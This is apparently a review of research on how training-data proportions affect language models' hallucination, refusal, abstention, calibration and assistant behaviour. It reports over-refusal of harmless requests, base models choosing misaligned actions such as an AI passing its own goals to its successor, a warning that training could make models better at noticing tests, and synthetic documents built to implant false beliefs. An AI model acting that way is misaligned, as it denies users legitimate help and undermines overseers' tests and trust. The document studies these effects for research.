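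More elaborate methods train a small model to find good weights for a large one. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes DoReMi, a 2023 method that minimises the worst excess loss on any source compared with a reference model. Yuan and colleagues' own method chooses the weights that make the validation text most probable, and they also compare methods by accuracy on downstream tasks. They found that the ranking of sources can reverse when the amount of data grows tenfold. Gu and colleagues' thresholds suggest a related risk, which is that a small model may gain nothing from a source that a large one could learn.

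The order of the training data and the weight given to each part of the loss also affect the result. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the same totals of general and mathematical text in different orders. Models that ended with mathematics solved 37% of a set of school problems, while those that started with it solved 0.8%. Mixing the two throughout training, at 7 to 1, gave 28%. Doubling the weight of the mathematics loss in that mixture raised the score to 39% and slightly improved general knowledge.

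Li and colleagues stress that reweighting a source's loss leaves the data unchanged. For an ideal predictor, however, doubling the weight on a source's loss has the same effect on the prior as doubling that source's share relative to the others. Doubling the weight on mathematical text would raise its prior from 12.5% to 22%. Li and colleagues evaluate their method with knowledge, mathematics and coding tests, which do not measure this shift.

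None of these targets is a measure of calibration, and calibration is not among the main challenges that Chen and colleagues list for the field. Loss on held-out text does reward calibrated probabilities, but it is a weak check on the prior. Suppose 1% of the validation documents are chemistry texts and the developer trains with 10%. For an ideal predictor, the wrong prior adds at most

0.99 · log(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.10) = 0.07

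to the average loss on a document. If documents have 1,000 tokens, that is 0.00007 per token, too little for a developer to notice. A user who types only "Mercury" would still get a prediction based on an 85% chance of chemistry instead of 34%.

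## How fine-tuning proportions affect false statements, refusals and confidence

Fine-tuning continues a language model's training on far less data than pretraining uses, often a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of examples. Adding or repeating a few hundred examples can therefore change the proportions of the data a lot. These proportions affect how often the model makes false statements, how often it declines to answer and how confident it is when it answers.

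### Facts that appear only once

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that calibrated models must hallucinate at a rate that depends on how many facts appear only once in the training data. Their theorem covers facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday.

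Suppose 20% of the statements in a training set give a fact that appears nowhere else in the set. By a classical estimate due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, about 20% of the facts in further text of the same kind would be new. A model that imitates the text well gives new facts about the same share of its output. But it has no way to tell the new truths from the far more numerous falsehoods, so nearly all of these statements are false. In words, the bound is

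rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

and in symbols, with probability at least 1 − δ,

g(H) ≥ M − Mis(g, p) − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here g(H) is the probability that the model generates a false statement, M is the number of facts seen exactly once divided by n, the number of training statements, and e^(−s) is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones. With a million training statements and δ = 1%, the last term is 0.006.

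The theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors, that the model writes without a prompt, and that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. It gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear often in the data or follow a rule, as in arithmetic.

Let p(y) be the probability of statement y in real text and g(y) the probability that the model generates it. In the sense used here, the model is calibrated if, for each value of g(y), all the statements with that value make up the same total share of real text as of the model's output. Mis(g, p) measures the total disagreement between these shares across all values of g(y).

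Calibration in Kalai and Vempala's sense differs from calibration over answers to questions, which ECE usually measures. Asked for a stranger's birthday, a model might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, since each date is right for about one stranger in 365. But if the model has to write down a date, it will be wrong about 364 times out of 365. A model that replies "I don't know" can have well-calibrated probabilities for the dates and make no false statement, but it is still miscalibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense if the text it learned from always gives a date.

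*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". It also explains why ordinary pretraining leads to calibration. Suppose the strings that a model gives more than a certain probability make up 60% of its output but only 50% of real text. Slightly lowering all their probabilities would reduce the training loss, so training should remove the mismatch if the model is flexible enough.

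In the extended bound, "I don't know" does not count as a fact seen once. A developer can therefore lower the minimum rate of false statements by making "I don't know" a more frequent answer to rare questions in the training data, and the model can remain calibrated to that data.

### Why a lower minimum may not mean fewer errors

Making a model less calibrated lowers the bound's minimum rate of false statements, but it does not necessarily reduce the actual rate, which can be anywhere above that minimum. Suppose 20% of facts appear once in the training data and the bound's small terms are negligible. One model draws 95% of its statements from its training data and invents 5%, while another draws 65% and invents 35%. If each model spreads its output evenly within those two groups, both have a miscalibration of 0.15, and the bound gives both a minimum of 5%. Yet about 5% of the first model's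 statements are false, compared with about 35% of the second's.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, make this precise. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it generates a statement absent from its training data. If the training data contains only truths, every false statement is an innovation. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions about facts, they prove that nearly every innovation is also false on average:

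average rate of false statements ≥ innovation rate · (1 − K/|U|)

where K is the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of statements missing from the training data. Miscalibration therefore reduces errors only if it moves probability from new statements to ones the model has already seen. A model that never innovates makes no false statements, but it can only repeat its training data. The result leaves out models that derive new truths from rules, because it treats all unseen statements as equally doubtful.

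### Repeating facts on purpose

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested both parts of the bound. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year, and varied how often the facts were repeated. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. Under the bound, a rate of only 50% when every fact was seen once requires a miscalibration of about 0.5, and they found that miscalibration did rise with the share of facts seen once.

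They then kept that share fixed and changed the calibration by adding one extra count for every pair of neighbouring items in a sample of the training statements. In some cases, doing this for 312 of 5,000 statements halved the rate of false statements. Doing it for all 5,000 had no effect, because doubling every count leaves the proportions unchanged.

For the second set of experiments, they fine-tuned four small transformers on 10,000 examples drawn from invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job and employer. Two of the models belonged to the T5 family, which reads a whole input in both directions before it writes, and two were versions of GPT-2, which reads only from left to right. The researchers repeated between 5% and 30% of the examples, usually five or ten times, either at the start of training or in its last third:

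| Model | Repetition at the start | Repetition at the end | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (two sizes) | Little effect on false statements | Fewer false statements | Little effect |
| GPT-2 (two sizes) | 8–10% fewer false statements | More false statements | Little effect |

The largest effect in this comparison was in the small T5 model when 28% of facts appeared only once. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times at the end of training cut its false statements by roughly 40%. Most current chat models process text from left to right, as GPT-2 does, so the smaller gain from early repetition is probably more relevant to them.

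Miao and Kearns report a significant effect in 6 of 8 configurations. The test they describe compares miscalibration before and after the repetition, so it confirms that repetition changed the model's calibration but not that it reduced false statements.

Much of the 40% drop in false statements could come from the model reciting the repeated biographies. With ten copies of each, the repeated 5% of examples make up 34% of the training data. If the model recited those biographies correctly in 34% of its output and made errors at the same rate as before in the rest, its false statements would fall by 34%. This would not help someone who asks about a person outside the repeated group.

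The results for questions fit this explanation. Miao and Kearns tested these by giving the models the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "birthday is", and checking the completion. The share of wrong completions stayed about the same after the repetition, but kept falling in the model trained without it. A developer who uses repetition therefore gives up some accuracy on questions in exchange for fewer errors in free writing.

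Repetition can also distort the model's estimates of how common things are. Ten copies multiply the odds of each repeated biography by about ten, and Miao and Kearns warn that a model may bring up such facts where they don't belong. They suggest that repeating facts seen only once would work better than repeating a random sample. That might help the model remember those facts, but it would not reduce the share of facts missing from the training data, because copying a fact adds no new information. The Turing–Good estimate of that share requires a random sample.

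### The share of refusals

Developers fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests by including examples of refusals. The share of such examples works like a class prior. If a request has features that are L times as common among refused requests as among answered ones, and refusals make up a share r of the examples, then a model that fits the data gives

odds of refusing = L · r/(1 − r)

For clearly harmful or clearly harmless requests, L is so large or so small that r hardly matters. The value of r does matter for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "How can I kill weeds?"

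*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early study, added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, mostly refusals, to 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned three open models on the mix. Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to make the models much less harmful, with no loss on general benchmarks. A model trained with 2,000 gave exaggerated safety responses to more than half of 50 harmless test prompts.

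The formula shows why this might happen. Increasing the number of safety examples from 100 to 2,000 raises the odds of a refusal in the data from 1:200 to 1:10. If the word "kill" is 50 times as common in refused requests as in others, and the model relies only on that word, its probability of refusing to help with the weeds rises from 20% to 83%.

Adding any kind of answered request brings this down by lowering r, and adding harmless requests that contain the same suspicious features brings it down by lowering L. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that a lack of such harmless requests was part of the problem.

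*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compares two kinds of training data for reducing refusals of harmless requests. The first is 248 harmless requests written to contain cues that set off refusals, which were extracted from a set of harmful requests. The second is about 22,000 general instructions. Models trained with the general instructions refused many harmless requests, while those trained with the 248 matched requests refused far fewer and still became safer on harmful ones. This suggests that the share of refusals in the training data isn't all that matters, since the general instructions lower the odds of a refusal there 89 times as much as the matched requests do.

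*STAR-1* (2025) describes a similar remedy for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Two such models had been fine-tuned on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. When up to 915 harmless variants of those requests were added to the training data, the share of harmless borderline requests that the models did not refuse rose from 68.9% to 78.1%. The variants changed both the proportions of the data and the meaning of the suspicious features, so the result doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

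The wording of the refusals may matter too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined a sample of 256 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' data and found that most refusals open with a set phrase and then give a reason. A model could easily learn to use the same phrase for anything suspicious, whereas a reason has to fit the particular request.

### The share of "I don't know" answers

Developers also train models to abstain from questions they cannot answer. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the developer tests the model on a set of questions and trains it to decline those it got wrong. The share of "I don't know" answers in the training data therefore depends on how hard the questions are. If the model gets 60% of them wrong, 60% of the answers become "I don't know". If users later ask easier questions and the model would get only 20% wrong, the learned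 odds of abstaining are six times too high (1.5 instead of 0.25).

Training a model to abstain can make it abstain too often. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) reports that R-Tuning, one such method, produced very high rates of "I don't know" even on answerable questions, and that training that accounts for how well the model knows each answer was better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

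Training data proportions also matter in reinforcement learning. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition math problems. They replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the problems with versions that another model had made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary number. Models received a reward of 1 for correctly answering an answerable problem or for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise.

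Training with no unanswerable problems made the models abstain less than before. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from declining 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems written by people to declining 8%. With 10% unanswerable problems in training, three of the four models learned to decline most of them:

| Model | Unanswerable problems declined: 0% in training | 10% in training | Accuracy on school problems: 0% | 10% | Accuracy on competition problems: 0% | 10% |
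|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 90% | 88% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% | 80% | 57% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% | 79% | 15% | 12% |

A share of 1% had little effect. At 30%, even the smallest model declined about 90% of unanswerable problems. At 50%, average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

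The reward explains why the share matters. Let u be the share of unanswerable problems, c the model's chance of solving a problem if it is answerable, and L the likelihood ratio of the problem's wording in favour of its being unanswerable. Saying "I don't know" earns more on average when

L > c · (1 − u)/u

For abstaining to be the better choice on a problem that the model would solve half the time (c = 0.5), L has to exceed 49.5 when u is 1%, 4.5 when u is 10% and 0.5 when u is 50%. When u is 50%, abstaining is better even if the wording makes the problem almost twice as likely to be answerable as not. Hard problems have a low c, so the model should start to abstain on them first.

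If a correct "I don't know" earned w points instead of 1, the right-hand side would be divided by w. Doubling the reward therefore has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the odds u/(1 − u). Elkan's theorem similarly lets a developer adjust class proportions instead of error penalties. In practice, a share of 1% may also give the model too few chances to learn that abstaining can earn points.

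Abstention does not fully explain the loss of accuracy, though. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost ten points on the competition problems even though it had barely learned to abstain. That test has only 40 problems, so chance may have played a part.

Shi and colleagues also found that the training carried over to factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 9% without the unanswerable mathematics in its training. They take this as evidence that models learn to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But the answerable questions they tested were all mathematical, and a model that declined every factual question would score 100% on the unanswerable set.

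A test needs both answerable and unanswerable questions to detect whether training that improves a model's answers also makes it abstain less when it should. *Omni-Persona* (2026) tests models on questions about a person using text, images and sound, and the right person is missing from the material in about half of the cases. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards raised the models' accuracy on answerable questions, but it also made them abstain less often when the person was missing.

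Post-training can raise or lower abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests successive versions of the open Tülu models on 20 datasets and finds that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers made them worse at abstaining. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that instruction tuning increased both accuracy and false abstention. Models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of answerable questions when it was offered as an option. The paper suggests that the models had learned a broad rule that "Unknown" is acceptable whenever a question takes some reasoning.

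### Confidence before and after post-training

A model can still be overconfident in the answers it gives. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contains an early and much-cited example, which Kalai and Vempala reprint. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities on a multiple-choice test closely matched how often it was right, but afterwards they matched much less well. Kalai and Vempala consider this consistent with their theorem, because post-training also reduced false statements, but they note that the test measures calibration over answers, not over generated statements.

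Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and tested the post-trained versions both with and without the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. These are averages over the six models:

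| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| After post-training, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| After post-training, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Every model became more accurate but less well calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 15.8 percentage points, of which 13.1 came from the changed weights and 2.7 from the template.

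The template matters partly because models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved an answer from the assistant's turn to the user's, average confidence fell by 16 to 27 points, depending on the measure, and calibration improved. This is a little surprising, because *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback can also make models adjust their confidence to agree with the user.

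In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five pairs of models, before and after post-training, on 22,267 factual questions that require a written answer. Expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.017 and 0.097 before post-training and between 0.262 and 0.400 after it. Wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95% became 10 to 35 times as common, rising from 50 to 1,768 in the Qwen3-8B pair.

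Their confidence measure is the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens. Predictable filler words raise this average, so a model that answers in full sentences can look more confident than one that gives only a name. This makes the comparison without the chat template important, and its results are less clear than Huang and colleagues suggest. They attribute most of the increase in confident errors to the changed weights. Their own counts point the other way for two of three models:

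| Model | Before post-training | After, no chat template | After, with chat template | Share of the increase that remains without the template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 34% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 15% |

Confident errors still became at least four times as common without the template, so post-training itself does cause some of the overconfidence.

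A model's stated confidence may not indicate whether its answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a test in which six frontier models had to pick out the answer written by someone of a given age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the model was right or higher when it was wrong.

In the terms used for clinical models, overconfidence is mainly an error of slope, rather than the error of intercept that rebalancing two classes produces. Subtracting a log-odds offset therefore can't remove overconfidence, but dividing the logits by a temperature may help. *BaseCal* (2026) mentions an earlier method that chooses the temperature so that the post-trained model's probabilities match the base model's.

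### Effects of the data and effects of the reward

Fine-tuning on example answers uses the same loss as pretraining, and the best possible fit reproduces the proportions in the data. If answer A is right for 60% of the questions that look alike to the model and B for 40%, the model should learn to give A a probability of 60%. If the model is instead trained on the same data with a reward of 1 for each right answer, the best policy is to give A a probability of 100%, because always choosing A earns 0.60 on average, while choosing A and B in those proportions earns 0.52.

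Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which keeps the probabilities from going all the way to 0 or 1. If the penalty has strength β and the starting model was calibrated, the log-odds of A become

log(0.6/0.4) + (0.6 − 0.4)/β

With β = 0.05, this is 4.4, or a probability of 99%.

Preference training can produce overconfidence in another way. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer supplies pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between their log-odds grows. If no other examples contradict the pair, the gap can grow without limit, like the coefficients of a logistic regression on separable data. Huang and colleagues tested a version that limits the gap when the model is uncertain. It reduced confident errors by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO on Mistral-7B. This is good evidence that overconfidence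 depends on the form of the objective as well as the mix of examples.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites a 2026 analysis which finds that fine-tuning on example answers tends to give calibrated confidence, while DPO and two common reinforcement-learning methods lead to overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a study in which reward models, which score answers during training, gave confident answers higher scores whether or not they were right. The training data can also contribute, because a model trained on example answers that never express doubt learns that doubt is rare. Another study cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues identifies instruction tuning and synthetic data as major causes of miscalibration.

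A different reward could encourage calibration. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score. They propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At a target of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points. Net benefit weights needless treatments by the same ratio. Kalai and colleagues propose this scoring for evaluations, but developers could also use it as a training reward.

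A developer could also have the model state a probability with each answer and use the Brier score as the penalty. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%, so the model minimizes its penalty by stating the true probability. *Abstain-R1* (2026) is closer to Shi and colleagues' approach. It first fine-tunes a small model on examples of abstention, then uses reinforcement learning on Shi and colleagues' unanswerable problems.

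The choice of training questions affects a model's calibration even when the reward for confidence is ideal. Suppose a model is right on 30% of the training questions and can't tell which ones. The Brier penalty then trains it to state 30% confidence. If users ask easier questions and the model gets 80% of them right but can't tell that they are easier, it will be badly underconfident. Its stated probabilities will be calibrated for the developer's mix of questions, just as a clinical model trained on balanced data is calibrated for a population in which half the patients are sick.

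## Steering a language model's behaviour with added or removed documents

Developers can also change how a model behaves as an assistant by changing the mix of its pretraining text. A chatbot is a language model cast in the role of an AI assistant, and much of what it has learned about that role comes from science fiction, news and research on how AI could go wrong. If the AI systems in this text mostly deceive people and seek power, the model may act the same way when told that it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They tested it by training models from scratch on corpora that differed only in their text about AI. Such text changes what they call the alignment prior, the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model (one without post-training) draws on when cast in a role.

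### Adding documents about how AI systems behave

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The four versions used different text about AI:

- The unfiltered model trained on the corpus as it stood.
- For the filtered model, a word list removed 9.3% of the pretraining text and 7.9% of the midtraining text, including nearly all negative portrayals of AI. Other documents, repeated, filled the gap.
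- A third model trained on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents in which an AI makes a harmful choice. These made up about 1% of the tokens.
- A fourth trained on the unfiltered corpus plus the same amount of text in which an AI makes the right choice.

Each of the test's 4,174 questions offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI that is designing its successor can pass on either its developers' goals or its own. A language model wrote 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook. For each article question, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind that put an AI in a similar situation. These included news reports, research papers and film plots. The models wrote no documents for the textbook questions.

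| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook questions are the stronger test. A model could do well on the article questions by repeating what the AI did in thousands of nearly identical stories, but it was trained on no such stories for the textbook questions. The aligned documents divided the odds of a misaligned choice by about 8 on the article questions and by about 10 on the textbook questions. The misaligned documents had a small effect on the article questions, which disappeared on the textbook questions. The two sets of questions share a format, an author and many topics, so these results show that the effect of the aligned documents extends to new scenarios of a familiar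 kind, but not that it extends to real work.

The unfiltered model's score is harder to interpret because that model had the strongest bias towards one position. Every question appears in both orders, so always picking the first option gives 50%, the same as choosing at random. Part of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models may therefore have nothing to do with AI stories, though a position bias cannot produce scores of 9% and 6%.

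Base rates alone don't explain the results either. If the model reproduced how often AI systems misbehave in documents about similar situations, and that rate was 45% in the natural text, the aligned documents would have to outnumber the natural ones about those situations by four to one to lower it to 9%. That is plausible even at 1% of the corpus, because little natural text describes situations that specific. But the same number of misaligned documents should then have raised the rate to 89%, and it reached only 51%.

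### Timing, post-training and cost

Misaligned documents had a much larger effect when they came late. Tice and colleagues trained further models that received synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end. They then gave all the models the same post-training, which consisted of about two million example conversations followed by preference training. These are the misaligned choices on the textbook questions:

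| Synthetic documents | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6% | 31.3% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 40.1% | 14.5% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 59.8% | 38.0% |
| Misaligned, at the end only | 67.9% | 38.1% |
| Aligned, throughout | 5.9% | 7.1% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 4.3% | 13.3% |
| Aligned, at the end only | 0.6% | 8.7% |

(The post-trained models had an instruction to be a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.)

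The benefit of the aligned documents persists through post-training, and a developer can get most of it without repeating pretraining. The models that received documents only at the end were trained on 500 million synthetic tokens, less than a tenth of the number used for the "throughout" models. The midtraining-only models were trained on the same number, but those tokens made up about 1% of the training mix, compared with 50% for the end-only models, and their base models changed less. Because share and timing changed together, it is unclear which mattered more.

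Unexpectedly, the model that trained on misaligned documents throughout made fewer than half as many misaligned choices after post-training as the model with no synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. This effect would be useful if it were reliable, but adding misaligned documents late in training left the post-trained models worse than the baseline. Each condition had only one training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

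General ability fell slightly but unevenly. The average score across seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when aligned documents were added throughout training, and to 47% when they were added late. The largest losses were on everyday physical reasoning (from 66% to 55%) and easy science questions (from 85% to 74%). Adding misaligned documents throughout also lowered the average, to 46%, so teaching good behaviour probably isn't itself the cause of the loss.

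Public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion worked much less well than documents about AI systems facing the dangerous choices in the test. Tice and colleagues point out that most of the words in a novel go to plot and scenery, and that small models may be unable to generalize from a friendly companion to a high-stakes decision.

### A changed role or a changed belief

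The aligned documents could have lowered the misaligned scores in two ways. The model may have come to believe that AI systems in general behave well. Or it may have learned to play a well-behaved character when told that it is an AI, without changing its estimate of how often other systems misbehave. The questions can't distinguish between these explanations because the model always answers as the AI in the story.

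The role a model is told to play can greatly change its answers, even when what it has learned about AI systems stays the same. As a check on their questions, Tice and colleagues gave them to GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, with two different instructions. It chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99% of the time when told to indicate what a misaligned AI would choose.

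To measure the belief, researchers would have to ask the trained models how often *other* AI systems deceive or seek power, and compare the answers with what those systems do. Tice and colleagues measured misaligned choices, personality traits and general ability. Two of their benchmarks test factual recall, but neither tests a model's predictions about AI systems, and no measure compares a model's probabilities with observed frequencies. The study therefore shows a large change in behaviour but does not show what happened to the model's calibration.

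OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) provides some evidence against a simple change of belief. OpenAI took a model about the size of its o4-mini and trained copies of it on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned or misaligned documents. It then trained these copies and an unaltered one to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models scored in the expected order, though closer together. On more realistic conversations, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly, at or above the unaltered model. On tasks the models carried out as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

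If the documents had mainly taught the models how AI systems behave, the two kinds should have moved behaviour in opposite directions. OpenAI suggests that both kinds may have made alignment more prominent for the models, whatever the AI in the story did. It also warns that such documents could make models better at noticing tests, and that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

### The objection that such training misinforms

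A developer who trains a model on documents in which AI systems nearly always make the right choice is deliberately moving the model's prior away from the truth. Real systems do misbehave. OpenAI, for example, has a test made from real ChatGPT conversations that reliably led to deceptive answers. A model that underestimates how often AI systems misbehave could be a poor monitor of other models and could give users false reassurance.

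Defenders can reply that the natural text isn't a fair sample either. Novelists and safety researchers write about AI disasters because they are dramatic or important, and nobody chose the proportions to match how real systems behave. Tice and colleagues' method also leaves the natural text in place. Many of their aligned documents describe an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it, so the model still learns that the action is possible. Defenders can also argue that training a model on predictions that it will behave well can make those predictions true.

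That last reply applies only to the model's own conduct, because training one company's model on stories about honest AI doesn't make any other company's model honest. The other replies show that a model need not be ignorant of misconduct, but not that it correctly estimates how often misconduct happens.

The objection has more force when documents present a convenient claim as an established finding. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) wanted to make a model more compassionate towards animals. Their template for one set of documents said Berkeley researchers had discovered that an assistant that learns to be helpful, harmless and honest also comes to empathise with other species, without being taught to. The documents also consistently showed concern for animal welfare leading to greater efficiency and innovation. Brazilek and Tidmarsh accept that compassion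 and efficiency must conflict at some point, but answer that many real decisions are nowhere near that point and that people often wrongly assume compassion requires sacrifice. This is a fair defence of documents saying that the two often go together, but it doesn't justify a corpus in which they always do.

The training did change the model's answers. In their main comparison, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on about 2,500 documents, or on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then scored it on 26 questions about matters such as farming and wildlife:

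| Later training on ordinary instructions | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The paper lists the effect's robustness to later fine-tuning among its contributions, but in this comparison the advantage of documents disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary examples. The comparison before this fine-tuning is also uneven, because the documents provided 27 times as many relevant training tokens.

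The scores are a poor guide to the model's beliefs. An answer earns points for raising harm to animals unprompted or for citing evidence that a species feels pain, so a model could score higher just because animals come up more often in its answers. The subject of the documents does affect the score, since training on documents about dense cities instead gave a score 11 percentage points lower. In another comparison, documents that tied compassion to AI assistants worked better than documents that praised compassion without mentioning AI, which suggests that the model learned partly about its own role.

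### Implanting a false fact

Other researchers try to change a model's belief and then check whether it worked. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they describe a world in which a false statement is true, have a language model write thousands of varied documents set in that world, and train the target model on them as if they were ordinary web text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in an open model with 70 billion parameters. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with the same number of ordinary web pages.

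The ordinary pages were included because, without them and without a marker at the start of each synthetic document, the model was too inclined to bring up the implanted fact in reply to unrelated questions. The Bayesian account of mixture weights would predict this, because 40,000 documents about cake temperatures teach a model both the temperature and that text is very often about cake temperatures.

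Slocum and colleagues propose three tests of how deeply a model believes an implanted fact. The first is generality, which is whether the model uses the fact when nobody asks about it, for instance when writing code for a smart oven. The second is robustness, which is whether the model maintains the fact when told that some of its training was false or when another model argues against it. The third compares the model's internal activity for the implanted statement with its activity for statements it learned normally.

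Telling the model in its prompt that the fact was true passed the first test for most facts but failed the second. Editing the weights directly, with a method designed to change single associations, did badly on all the tests. Training on synthetic documents usually passed both behavioural tests. Letting a 32-billion-parameter model with implanted facts reason for up to 1,200 tokens and look for contradictions made almost no difference, and it rarely rejected the facts.

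The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. One model learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square). The model used the cube in physics problems, but could point out the error when asked to find it in a text that made the same claim. The Bayesian account would explain this by treating the request to find errors as evidence about which kind of document comes next. In documents that correct physics mistakes, the inverse-square law is still the right answer. If this explanation is right, the probability the model assigns to the claim depends on the prompt, and a researcher who asks in only one way will measure only one of several probabilities.

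For the third test, Slocum and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most implanted facts as true and the facts they had replaced as false. But they did much the same for facts given in a prompt, which models abandon under pressure, so passing this test doesn't prove a firm belief. In a stricter version, the researchers also trained probes on implanted facts to try to distinguish them from genuine knowledge. These probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all the invented events from after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five from before it. Detection doesn't prove disbelief either, since the probes may have picked up on words expressing surprise, which were unusually common in the synthetic documents.

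These tests all measure which version of a fact a model prefers. In the behavioural tests, a judge classified each answer as closer to the true or the false version and skipped unclear ones. A model could pass by answering "450°F" every time, whether it gave that temperature a probability of 60% or 99%, so belief depth does not measure calibration.

### Beliefs that the training text never states

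Training can also change a model's belief without stating it. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) based their prediction on the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. It holds that a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes how a person reacts to events, what they notice and how they explain what happens. The researchers therefore trained models only on brief reactions and tested whether the belief and its other effects would follow.

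Researchers fine-tuned ten open models, from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on about 340 replies to everyday events such as a late bus. Each set of replies reflected one of six beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies. The models then took a clinician-written questionnaire that offered six replies to each situation, one for each belief. On kinds of questions the training hadn't covered, such as how to cope with a setback or why it happened, the models chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, compared with 16.7% before training. Training on neutral replies to the same events did not have this effect.

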